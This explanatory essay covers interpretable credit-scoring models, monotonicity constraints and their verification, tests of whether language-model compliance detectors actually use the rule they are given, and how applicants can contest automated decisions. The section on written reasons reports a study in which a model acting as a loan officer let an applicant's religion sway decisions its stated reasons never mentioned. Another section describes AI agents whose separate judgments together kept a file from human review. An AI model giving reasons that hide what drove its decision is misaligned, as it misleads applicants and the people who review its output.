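All of these tools reconstruct interactions from a model that someone else may have built without thinking about them. An alternative is to choose a model that lists its interactions. A *generalized additive model* adds up one curve per feature, like the additive models that Wang and Gupta trained on the law students. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, considered such models significantly less accurate than ones that permit interactions, and proposed adding a small number of pairs:

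$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Each $f_i$ is the curve for one feature, each $f_{ij}$ is the surface for one pair of features, and $g$ converts the prediction to a scale on which the effects add up. *InterpretML* (2019) introduced a fast implementation called the Explainable Boosting Machine.

During training, the algorithm first builds the curves from many small trees, visiting the features in rotation. It then fits a simple model of each possible pair of features to the remaining errors. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023), it ranks the pairs by how much they reduce the error. By default it keeps the top ten, according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023). In a dataset with 46 features, that means ten of the 1,035 pairs.

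This selection protects the tenure rule to some extent. If the model leaves out every pair that includes tenure, the effect of tenure is the same for everybody, and one curve shows whether it ever falls as tenure increases. But the ranking uses error over all the records, so it may leave out an interaction that matters a great deal to a small group, such as the young cancer patients in the pneumonia data, in favor of one that matters slightly to everyone.

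A reviewer sees each curve as a graph and each pair as a heatmap, a grid whose colors show how much each combination adds or subtracts. In the lender's case, the tenure curve would rise by 0.25, the average effect. The heatmap for tenure and seasonal work would show +0.225 for seasonal workers with short tenure and −0.225 for those with long tenure, a fall of 0.45. The net change for seasonal workers would be 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.2, which breaks the rule. A reviewer who checks only the curve will miss this and pass the model. If tenure appears in four heatmaps, she has to add the changes from all four to the change in the curve. Explainable Boosting Machines can also include interactions among three features, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the standard overview of the model doesn't display them.

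In *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code*, Ravina, Sterling and colleagues (2021) think that readers of such plots naturally discount the fine detail of a jagged curve unless somebody tells them what to look for. They replaced each curve with a few straight segments and printed the model as ordinary source code. In a model that predicts reoffending, three points define the contribution of previous offenses: −0.84 for none, −0.45 for one, and 2.15 for 38. A reader can see that the predicted risk never falls as offenses accumulate, and a company can have several people review the code as it would any other software. However, the technique applies only to functions of one feature, so it is little help with a complicated heatmap.

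### The argument over black boxes

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining black box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation in place of the model. She also denied that black box models are generally more accurate on structured data with meaningful features, the kind that banks and courts mostly use.

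Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to credit in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. They describe a customer whose credit score comes with praise for using little credit and a warning that having fewer than five accounts looks risky. Each notice may be correct about the score, but without the calculation behind it, she can't reconcile them or tell whether to open more accounts.

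The group then used about 10,000 home equity credit applications, each with 23 features, to build a model whose whole calculation is visible. The model groups the features, computes a risk score for each group, and combines the scores. The group reports that carefully designed models of this kind may be no less accurate than black boxes. FICO, the credit-scoring company that supplied the data, gave the group's entry an award in a public competition on explainable machine learning.

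On the tables of numbers that lenders use, evidence since 2001 mostly supports Rudin's view that interpretable models need not be less accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman had written that year, as Goldstein and colleagues quote him, that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests from 2023 in which Explainable Boosting Machines performed comparably to XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree library. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, compared an ordinary neural network with an additive one, which learns a separate curve for each feature. On a public credit dataset, the ordinary network had an AUC of 79.5% and the additive one 79.8%. On criminal records from Florida, the figures were 71.9% and 71.8%. But a model that matches XGBoost may still be less accurate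 than the tabular foundation models that lenders now consider, so a lender should repeat the comparison on its own data.

Another objection is that a readable model can still be absurd. Chen and Ye's additive network for heart failure, trained on the records of 299 patients, learned to associate high blood pressure and diabetes with better survival. Like the asthma rule, this pattern was plain from the curves. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) also notes that a transparent model need not agree with what an expert knows. It proposes training the most accurate model first and then having an expert prune or extend it, even if accuracy falls.

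I think this objection is weaker than it looks, because a black box could have learned the same thing about diabetes without anyone finding out. The argument for interpretable models is strongest where they lose little accuracy and errors have serious consequences, as in much of lending. But the argument depends on someone reading the model, and an applicant gains nothing from a readable model that the lender keeps secret.

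### Building the rule into the model

Making violations impossible is safer than relying on a reviewer, who can miss them. A *monotonicity constraint* does this by imposing the rule's inequality, $f(x, z+\delta) \ge f(x, z)$, during training.

Chen, Lin and colleagues represent an outside credit rating in a way that prevents a higher rating from increasing the predicted risk. The model adds 0.782 to the risk score if the rating is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, another 0.595 if it is below 76 and another 0.768 if it is below 81. It also subtracts 1.094 for everyone whose rating is on file. An applicant rated 33 meets all four conditions and gets a total of 1.799 from this feature, while an applicant rated 72 meets only the last two and gets 0.269. Training can set the four additions to any amounts that are not negative, so a higher rating never adds points, whatever the training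 data.

Many reasonable expectations compare two features, and the simple constraint doesn't cover these. A payment that is 90 days late should count against a borrower more than one that is 30 days late. Chen and Ye formalize such rules for a model $f$ that predicts the risk of default. Let $x_\beta$ count the more serious events, $x_\gamma$ the less serious ones, and $x$ stand for everything else. The rule requires that

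$$f(x_\beta,\; x_\gamma + c,\; x) \le f(x_\beta + c,\; x_\gamma,\; x) \quad \text{for every } c > 0.$$

Adding serious events must raise the predicted risk at least as much as adding the same number of minor ones. The *weak* form requires this only when the borrower starts with equal numbers of both ($x_\beta = x_\gamma$), while the *strong* form requires it for any starting numbers.

The difference matters to a borrower who already has one payment 60 to 89 days late and one more than 90 days late, and who has just missed another by a month. If she pays now, she will have one late payment in each of the three classes. If she waits another month, the new one will move up a class. Chen and Ye trained one model to obey the weak rule and another to obey the strong rule, and the two treat her choice differently:

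| What she does | Late payments of 30–59, 60–89 and 90+ days | Risk, weak rule | Risk, strong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays now | 1, 1, 1 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Waits a month | 0, 2, 1 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Under the weak rule, she improves her credit score by paying later. The two models have different scales, so only comparisons within each column are meaningful.

The weak-rule model goes wrong because it is additive. It adds 0.8 for a first payment that is 30 to 59 days late, whatever else is on the file, but only 0.3 for a second payment that is 60 to 89 days late, because the effect of repeated lateness levels off. To avoid this, the weight of a minor late payment has to depend on the serious ones, which requires a feature interaction. Chen and Ye prove more generally that if the effect of the serious event ever levels off completely, an additive model can satisfy the strong rule only by ignoring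 the minor event. So although interactions are a main way that models break rules, a model sometimes can't follow a rule without one. The interaction also makes the model harder to read, because the reviewer needs tables for three features at once instead of three curves.

The strong rule did not measurably reduce accuracy. On the credit data, the strong-rule model had an AUC of 80.2%, against 80.0% for the weak-rule model. On the Florida records, the weak-rule model assigned a higher risk to someone with one felony and one misdemeanor than to someone with two felonies, and the strong rule corrected that ordering too.

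### Searching for a counterexample

To enforce their rules, Chen and Ye test the model at a grid of evenly spaced points during training, penalize it wherever it breaks a rule, and increase the penalty until no violations remain at those points. The model could still break a rule between the points, and they acknowledge that they cannot yet certify that it doesn't.

*Formal verification* can prove that a tree ensemble follows a rule for every possible input, or else find an input that breaks it. This is possible because each tree only compares features with fixed cut-offs. If the cut-offs for tenure across all the trees are 2, 5 and 10 years, the model treats 6 years and 9 years the same, and only four ranges of tenure matter. The same holds for every other feature, so the infinite range of possible applicants reduces to a finite number of cases.

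To test the tenure rule, an engineer describes two imaginary applicants who differ only in tenure, and adds the condition that the one with longer tenure gets the lower score. She gives this description to a program called a solver, which looks for values that satisfy all of it. Each applicant reaches one end point, or *leaf*, of every tree, and the applicant's score is the sum of the values at those leaves.

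With 500 trees of eight leaves each, there are $8^{500}$ combinations of leaves, but the solver can rule out most of them without checking each one. For example, no applicant can be in both a leaf that requires less than 2 years of tenure and one that requires more than 5. Once the solver has fixed the leaves of the first 100 trees, it can also calculate the most the other 400 could contribute. If even that would not bring the longer-tenured applicant's score below the other applicant's, the solver drops every combination that starts with those 100 leaves.

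For the lender's model, the search would return two seasonal workers, one with short tenure and a score of 0.5 and one with long tenure and a score of 0.3. It would find them even if seasonal workers made up one applicant in a million, which methods based on averages or samples can't guarantee. If the search ends without finding such a pair, the rule holds for everyone. But the work can grow exponentially with the number of trees, so the solver may run out of time before it finds a pair or shows that none exists. The search may also return someone who can't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The engineer then adds a condition that excludes such people and runs the search again.

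### Rules inferred from data

A solver or a constraint needs a rule that somebody has already written down. In *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2023) present SQRL, a system that instead infers rules from a model's training data and then counts how often the model breaks them. A user supplies a template, such as "if the object is a car, the ratio of its width to its height lies between two bounds", and SQRL fills in bounds that hold for 98% of the training examples. In most of the tasks, it then kept only rules whose bounds were similar on a separate part of the data.

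SQRL generated its largest set of rules, about 300,000, from the records of 70,000 patients for a model that predicts cardiovascular disease. The researchers tested the model against 400 of those rules. The rules concern statistics over batches of 4,096 patients, so a violation doesn't identify any patient whom the model misjudged. With only 35 rules, the researchers found the most violations, about 158,000, in a different model, which fills in missing measurements from intensive care.

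The researchers then used *test-time adaptation*, which adjusts some of the model's parameters on new cases, without the right answers, so that its outputs break fewer of the inferred rules. In the intensive-care task this removed 68.7% of the violations and cut the mean squared error from 0.0077 to 0.0052. In the cardiovascular task it removed 38.1% of the violations, but the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, rose only from 80.10% to 80.12%.

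Some of the rules SQRL infers match rules that people hold, such as the range doctors accept for the Glasgow Coma Score, a measure of consciousness. But inferred rules describe what usually happened in the data, which may not be what the institution's rules require. If a lender used to refuse nearly every applicant over 60, SQRL could infer a rule to refuse them, and adaptation would then push the model towards breaking the law more consistently. Naik and colleagues accept that SQRL can infer rules from spurious correlations, though they expect few such correlations to hold in 98% of the data. A discriminatory policy that staff applied strictly might well hold that often. Adaptation also changes the model after the institution has approved it, so any earlier proof that it obeys a rule no longer applies.

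SQRL is therefore more useful for finding candidate rules. A bank could read a few hundred inferred regularities, adopt those it is willing to defend, and investigate the rest.

### What a constraint leaves out

Even a proven monotonicity rule holds only when all other features are fixed, so it may not cover a real change in an applicant's circumstances. Suppose a model uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio. The rule guarantees that a higher income won't hurt an applicant if the ratio stays the same, but that happens only if her debts grow in proportion to her income. If her debts don't change, the ratio falls, and guaranteeing that the raise won't hurt her requires a second constraint, that a lower ratio never lowers the score. Similarly, an employee who stays in her job for another year is also a year older, so her score can fall without violating the rule that longer tenure must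 not lower it.

Constraints also cover only the rules that someone thought of. A verifier would not have reassured the pneumonia researchers, because they worried about patterns they hadn't found, and a verifier checks only the rules it is given.

Exceptions are harder still. A hospital could require that predicted risk rise with age only for patients without cancer, but it would first have to know about the young cancer patients. Imposing the constraint too early can hide them, because the model can no longer show that their risk is high, and its curve will be flat where risk in the data falls with age. It therefore makes sense to train a model without the constraint first, look at where it breaks the rule, and consider whether any of those cases deserve an exception.

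Some rules can't be translated into an inequality. Suppose a lender's policy is to refuse people whose debts are unreasonably high. No column in the data records what is reasonable, so a developer might substitute a debt-to-income ratio above 45%. A solver can then prove that the model follows the 45% rule for every possible applicant. But the model would still refuse a newly qualified surgeon with large student debts and a signed contract for a well-paid job, although a loan officer who read the policy might find her debts reasonable.

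## Does giving a language model the written rule remove the conflict?

A lender that wants to refuse people with unreasonably high debts can give its policy and the applicant's file to a *large language model*, a neural network trained to produce text, and ask for a decision with reasons. The lender no longer has to translate "unreasonably high" into a 45% cut-off, and the model can consider the surgeon's signed contract. If the policy changes, the lender edits a document instead of retraining the model. An institution can also use a language model as a *compliance detector*, which reads a case and a rule and outputs whether the case breaks the rule.

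Giving a language model the written rule does not necessarily remove the conflict, because the learned weights still determine what the model does with the text, and its output may not depend on the rule. Anyone can read the policy that the model received, but the patterns in the weights that can cause conflicts remain hidden.

### One file under two rules

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets organizations keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires. A company might turn this principle into a rule that staff must delete customer data within 90 days. If it keeps a customer's data for 400 days, it breaks the rule and a detector flags the case. But the detector still flags the case if someone deletes the rule or replaces it with an unrelated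 one.

Now suppose the company changes only the limit, from 90 days to 500. To apply the rule, a system has to find the limit $L$ in the policy and the storage time $t$ in the case, and output a violation only if $t > L$. Here $t$ is 400 days, so the verdict must change from a violation to no violation. If the company merely writes "ninety days" instead of "90 days", the verdict must stay the same. If the company deletes the rule, the system has no limit to compare with $t$ and should output that it can't give a verdict.

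The company asked whether the file breaks the rule it supplied, so the detector should not flag a file that follows that rule. Keeping the data for 500 days may itself breach the GDPR, but if the company also wants to know whether its rule is lawful, it should ask that separately. If the detector flags the file because of the GDPR, the company will record violations against employees who followed the policy.

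Sadhu and colleagues use the term *rule blindness* for a detector's failure to change its verdict when the rule it is meant to apply is removed or replaced.

### Testing whether the rule matters

The simplest test is to delete the rule. Sadhu and colleagues built a detector that reads a language model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They tried it on cases from 20 areas, including data protection, health privacy and finance. Its AUC was 0.952 with the correct rule in the text and 0.955 with either no rule or a rule from a different area. When they kept the rule and removed the case, the AUC fell to 0.563, a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

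The test cases may partly explain that result. If a case's wording reveals whether it breaks the rule, a detector can score well without using the rule. The researchers therefore tested a model that uses only word counts. They ran it on seven public compliance benchmarks and judged that it could solve four of them without relating the rule to the case. On DynaBench, which tests dialogues against company policies, word counts from the dialogue alone gave an AUC of 0.982. On AIReg-Bench, where human experts supplied the labels, the AUC was 0.957.

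The count of four needs two qualifications. The DynaBench shortcut works only within the test set, since a word-count model trained on the benchmark's separate training data did little better than chance. On SafePyramid, the word-count model used only the rule's text, not the conversation, so it did have access to the policy. Still, a high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that a detector applies the rule. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores of up to 86.0% on DynaBench for another activation-based detector. F1 penalizes both missed violations and false alarms.

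To exclude these shortcuts, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of questions, each of which crosses two rules with two cases. In one set, rule A lets a bank use simplified checks on a dormant retail account below 1,000 dollars and on a dormant institutional account below 5,000. Rule B swaps the two limits. Both cases concern a dormant account holding 2,500 dollars:

| | Retail account | Institutional account |
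|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule B | Compliant | Violation |

Each set pairs two rules with two cases, giving four combinations. Each case violates one rule but not the other, and each rule is violated in only one case, so neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the answer. A detector that ignores the rule must give the same verdict on a case under both rules, so it gets exactly two of the four combinations right. Random guessing has a 1 in 16 chance (6.25%) of getting all four right.

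The researchers ran many detectors on these sets, including LPG-4B, a guard model built to apply whatever policy it receives. They also asked a general language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for an immediate one-word verdict, and then asked it to reason step by step first:

| Detector | AUC | Sets with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| Rachmil and colleagues' detector | 0.498 | 0% |
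| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG-4B | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Best detector trained on the crossed sets | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard sort text into fixed categories of harm and never receive the rule, so they can't be expected to follow it. Researchers tested LPG-4B, which does receive the rule, on 200 violating cases, each with the broken rule listed among irrelevant ones. It flagged 182. When they removed the broken rule, the model changed its verdict to safe in 44.5% of those 182 cases. When they replaced the rule with a version that permitted the conduct, it changed its verdict in only 13 cases (7.1%). Yet it gave the correct list position of the broken rule 91–95% of the time. The model may be finding the rule on the right topic and treating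 the match as a violation. Whatever the cause, a citation of the right rule is poor evidence that the model based its verdict on that rule.

Some detectors are more sensitive than this. *LPG* (2026), the paper that introduced the guard, reports a similar removal test on other models. The general model Qwen3-4B correctly changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specially trained to detect policy violations, did so in 36%. Reasoning therefore helped in two tests by different groups.

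How much the written rule helps is uncertain. The 74.4% comes from about 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt and one random seed, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 85%. Sadhu and colleagues present it as proof that the sets are solvable, and do not claim that reasoning is necessary or sufficient. The models tested on the crossed sets had at most about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none was a frontier model. Rachmil and colleagues' detector had to use its existing categories and was not calibrated on the new rules. Sadhu and colleagues all work at Lexsi Labs, whose own detector is in the comparison, and their paper is a preprint. They report that the Lexsi Labs detector is also rule-blind and that it missed a performance target they had set in advance.

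### Changes of substance and changes of wording

Newer general-purpose models respond to the policy more clearly. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four models judge records of AI agents' actions against a written safety policy. These were low-cost models of the kind companies run at scale, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe.

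But rewording a policy also changed verdicts when the meaning stayed the same. For instance, the researchers moved an exception from the middle of a rule to a section at the top, and three people confirmed that the two versions were equivalent. Such rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occur when a model reads an identical prompt twice. A lender whose model behaved this way could turn an approval into a refusal by reorganizing its policy. A much larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often after these rewrites than when it reread an identical prompt. Even so, 31% of its observed verdict changes were on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite.

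These models respond strongly to lenient policies, but they may be responding to the policy's tone rather than applying the rule to the case. For example, the strict version might forbid "any violation" and the lenient one "clear and significant violations". The crossed sets exclude this explanation, because rules A and B have the same tone and differ only in which limit belongs to which account. Someone would need to test the strongest current models on sets like these to learn whether they are rule-blind.

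Training may help. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes a model trained on pairs of cases in which one difference, such as whether a figure crosses a threshold, changes the correct action. The model got both cases right in 98.7% of test pairs, compared with 30% without this training. The researchers do not call this rule-following, because the facts differed within each pair while the rule stayed the same, so the model might have learned a pattern of decisions without using the supplied rule. They had not yet run the test that changes only the rule.

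### Breaking a rule into checks

An institution can also break a rule into parts instead of asking a model to apply all of it at once. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARDEN, a system that applies written rules to images. A language model first splits the rule into *atomic checks*, which are yes-or-no questions about what a picture contains, and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". Other models then answer the questions for each picture, and ordinary code combines the answers.

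Their example is a real advertisement for an online casino with a cartoon mascot. Until 2022, the British advertising code prohibited gambling ads that appealed more to children than to adults. The revised code prohibits any strong appeal to children, whatever the appeal to adults, unless the advertiser has taken steps to limit the risk. GUARDEN turns the revised rule into

$$(\text{character} \lor \text{text} \lor \text{whole ad}) \land \lnot\,\text{mitigation},$$

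where each term in the first bracket is true if that element appeals strongly to children. The ad passed under the old rule and failed under the new one, which matches the actual rulings. This is the kind of change that the 400-day file requires, though it is a single case.

Kim and colleagues also compared GUARDEN with a model that received the full text of each rule. On Meta's content rules, the full-text model reported a spurious violation in 12.1% of image-rule pairs, compared with 2.0% for GUARDEN. For the rule on dangerous organizations, the figures were 52.8% and 7.8%. GUARDEN also caught 70.0% of the real violations on the same set of rules, while the full-text model caught 16.5%, so GUARDEN was not just more lenient.

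Factual questions reduced false violations here, which is surprising because they had the opposite effect on people in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments. Kim and colleagues think a rule's condemning language can push a model towards finding a violation. A school or platform that splits its rules into factual questions therefore can't assume that doing so will make its verdicts stricter or more lenient.

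Someone still has to answer each check, and that can take judgment, as with "Does the mascot appeal strongly to children?" Splitting up the lender's debt policy would make the question "Are these debts unreasonable for this person?" little easier to answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARDEN handles only deduction from explicit rules, not analogies with earlier cases or expert judgment. But an applicant can now dispute the answer to a specific check, or point out that the lender left out an exception when it split up the rule.

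### When every step complies

Correct checks can still miss a breach if each covers only one step of a longer process. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe an insurer that uses a series of AI agents and must refer an account to a manager if its losses over the last five years exceed $250,000. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the referral check correctly finds that the account is under the limit and sends it for an automatic quote. Another agent correctly reads a later document that adds a $75,000 loss, but that agent's job doesn't include referrals. The insurer then quotes an account with $285,000 of losses without a manager having seen it.

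Sometimes nobody checks the total. For example, a purchasing agent might be allowed to spend up to 100 dollars at a time and 250 dollars a day. Three purchases of 90 dollars would each be within the first limit, but together they would total 270 dollars, which exceeds the second.

The fault is harder to find when the steps involve judgment. Suppose an insurer must escalate any file with three or more material exceptions, and a submission has four. One agent decides that two conflicting locations are the same property, another treats a loss as a duplicate, and a third classes a small discrepancy in floor area as immaterial. That leaves one exception, so nobody escalates the file. Any one decision alone would have left three, enough to escalate. Together, the agents determined that no person would see the file, although none of them had the authority to decide that.

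A human reviewer at the end may not help either, because the file may no longer contain the facts she needs. In another example, the original submission describes a prior loss as "under investigation", and a later summary keeps the amount but drops those two words. After several summaries, each accurate but incomplete, the underwriter sees only one of the five facts that mattered and approves an account she should have referred.

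Each problem needs a different repair. The insurer can rerun the referral check on the final total and count exceptions from the original documents. The company with the purchasing agent needs a running total. Checking the summaries means returning to the full submission, which Kurady and colleagues admit costs almost as much as making the decision without automation. None of these repairs works if the system has deleted the evidence. Their examples are invented and they ran no experiment, so the paper doesn't show how common such breaches are. Three of the four authors have email addresses at the same company, Runctrl, and may have a commercial interest in the detector they propose.

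### Are the written reasons the real ones?

When a language model reasons step by step, it produces a text called a *chain of thought*. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), an explanation is *faithful* only if it identifies all the factors that caused the output and correctly describes how they combined. A chain of thought can fail this test and still persuade an applicant that it shows why she was refused.

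In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as loan officers, recruiters and admissions officers. The researchers made pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, compared the decisions, and used another model to check whether the written reasons cited that attribute. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other without citing religion in either decision. In its written reasons, the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern for the refused application but was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness for the approved one.

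Across 2,500 synthetic applications, this model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Among the pairs where the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. The effect is small, and the reasons did cite the attribute for many other combinations of model and attribute. But the bank in this example would have broken a legal rule on religion, and reading the reasons would not have revealed the violation.

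Other research suggests when written reasoning deserves more trust. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. Studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and may keep writing after they have settled on an answer. But reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. That probably applies to the crossed sets, where Llama 3.1 8B failed without it. A loan decision may not require it, since a model can form an overall impression of the file and then write reasons for either outcome. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output. That would disadvantage applicants, who are likely to receive only the visible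 output.

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant and cites a debt-to-income ratio of 46% in its written reasons. If that figure is wrong, she can ask for a review, as Aisha could, whether or not the ratio was the real reason. If it is correct, she needs to know whether it decided the case. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models' outputs consistent with one another, describes testing this by changing the factor given as decisive and checking whether the decision changes too. If the bank enters a much lower ratio, such as 30%, in a copy of her file and the model still refuses her, the stated reason was not decisive.

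If the model now approves, the ratio mattered, but her religion may have mattered too. In a borderline file, a high ratio could bring the applicant close to refusal, and the sentence about religion could then lead the model to refuse. The bank therefore also has to change details that the reasons don't mention. The applicant can't do this without access to the model, and she can't tell from the reasons which other details to change.

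Even if the model approves the loan after the bank removes the sentence about religion, the reversal might be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues used 2,500 applications to establish a difference of 3.7 points, and the applicant has only one. The reversal is a good reason to open a review, but weak evidence on its own for overturning the refusal. She has a stronger argument if the policy, correctly applied, entitles her to the loan, because that argument doesn't depend on knowing why the model refused her.

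## What can the person affected prove?

An applicant who wants a bank to reverse a refusal has to show that something is wrong with the decision about her. Showing that the model makes mistakes isn't enough, because every model does. Freiesleben and colleagues rank four things she might show, from the strongest grounds for a reversal to the weakest:

| Finding | What it means for a refused applicant |
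|---|---|
| Normatively incorrect decision | She would have repaid |
| Epistemically incorrect decision | Her true features and the bank's threshold called for an approval |
| *Somewhere contestable* decision | The model gets the decision wrong for her or for someone with very similar features |
| *Somewhere inaccurate* model | The model gets the probability wrong for her or for someone with very similar features, whether or not this changes a decision |

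They argue that popular explanation methods establish only the last two, even when the person reading the explanation has sound common sense.

### Explanations that clash with common sense

The hope that explanations will help people contest decisions rests largely on an idea from Selbst and Barocas. An explanation reveals what the model does, and a person notices that it makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea on an invented model with one feature, $x$, which runs from 0 to 1 and can stand for savings. A person's true chance of repaying equals $x$. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank should therefore approve people above 0.5 and refuse everyone else. But the model estimates

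$$\hat p(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 0.5 \\ 2-2x & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

which climbs to 1 in the middle of the range and then falls back to 0:

| Savings, and true chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
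| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Approve | Refuse |

Two people count as very similar here if their savings differ by less than 0.1.

A counterfactual explanation can conflict with a *continuity rule*, which requires that very similar people get the same decision. Suppose an applicant at 0.20 learns that the model would have approved her at 0.26. If both cases deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them. But the table shows that it is wrong about 0.26, so the bank should have refused both. Similarly, the German borrower whose refusal became an approval when the request rose from 1,344 to 1,382 can show that the tree was wrong about one of the two requests, but not which one.

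A monotonicity rule can conflict with the output of LIME, which runs the model on many slight variations of a person's record and fits a weighted sum to the results. The sign of each weight indicates whether more of that feature raises or lowers the score for records similar to that person's. For the same German borrower, LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight of 0.0614, so asking for more seemed to help her.

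In the invented model, LIME would indicate that more savings lower the score of an applicant at 0.60. If savings never make people less likely to repay, some estimates near her must be wrong, such as the model's estimate of 0.90 at 0.55. But everyone within 0.1 of her has a better than even chance of repaying, and the model approves them all, so it makes no wrong decisions in that range. The same can happen near a refused applicant. Suppose that, among people like that applicant, the true chance of repaying rises with savings from 0.2 to 0.3, while the model's estimate falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The model is right to refuse them even though its estimate moves in the wrong direction.

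Even the conclusion that some estimate is wrong requires LIME's weighted sum to fit the model well. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this conclusion follows if the average squared error of the fit is smaller than the variance of the feature's own contribution to the sum. If the model's score never fell as savings rose, a falling line would have an average squared error at least as large as that variance. In the invented example, the error is zero and the variance is about 0.013 if LIME samples evenly between 0.5 and 0.7.

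The third pairing uses *Anchors*, a method that searches for a short list of conditions such that, as long as a person meets them, small changes to the rest of her record almost never change the model's decision. For the shallow German tree, the anchor was the two conditions on the checking account and the loan duration, and the tree refused all 83 training borrowers who met them. The human counterpart is a *reason rule*, under which certain facts are sufficient grounds for a decision. The researchers' example was that a borrower who wants a loan of more than 31 months and has savings above a certain level should get it. Ten of those 83 borrowers also met this rule's conditions, so the tree and the rule cannot both be right about them.

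In the invented model, an anchor covers the people between 0.25 and 0.75, all of whom the model approves, and a correct reason rule requires the bank to refuse everyone below 0.5. The two conflict over people between 0.25 and 0.5. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the model is still right to approve an applicant at 0.55, but the reason rule doesn't cover her. If a correct rule did cover her and required the opposite decision, the decision about her would be wrong, and she could prove it from the rule without the anchor.

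A reason rule without exceptions is hard to find. For example, a bank may refuse a loan to an applicant with a very high salary because of their debts. An applicant is most likely to find a usable rule in the bank's own written policy, if it promises approval to everyone who meets certain conditions.

### Rules about what a decision depends on

These results concern decisions that misjudge a person. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside ethical objections such as discrimination, where a counterfactual can prove much more. If a bank has banned the use of age and a refused applicant learns that it would have approved her at a younger age, the counterfactual is evidence of a breach in her own case, because the rule restricts what the decision may depend on. Nobody has to work out whether the model judged her more accurately at her real age or at the younger one.

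A monotonicity rule that the institution has adopted is an intermediate case. If the ski instructor in her tenth winter learns that the invented lender approves her first-winter colleagues, she can prove that it broke its rule on job tenure. But this does not prove that she should get the loan, because the rule only compares her with someone who has shorter tenure. The lender could comply either by approving her or by refusing first-winter instructors as well.

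### Correcting the file and adding to it

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal. One is an incorrect feature value, such as the debt-to-income ratio in Aisha's file, a duplicate entry in a credit history, or a court judgment against someone else with the same name. They prove that if the model is right about an applicant's true features, and these would have led to a different decision, then the refusal was epistemically incorrect. The bank can hardly dispute the assumption that the model is right, because it relies on the model itself.

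To use this argument, the applicant needs to see her record. She also needs *what-if access*, which lets her run the model on a limited number of altered inputs that she chooses. Before spending weeks collecting documents, Aisha could then enter her true ratio and see whether correcting it would get her the mortgage.

When the file is accurate but incomplete, the person affected can offer *overruling evidence*, a relevant fact that the model has no input for and that would change the decision if the institution considered it. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce drafts, handwritten notes or a version history of the essay. The newly qualified surgeon could show a lender the signed contract for her new job.

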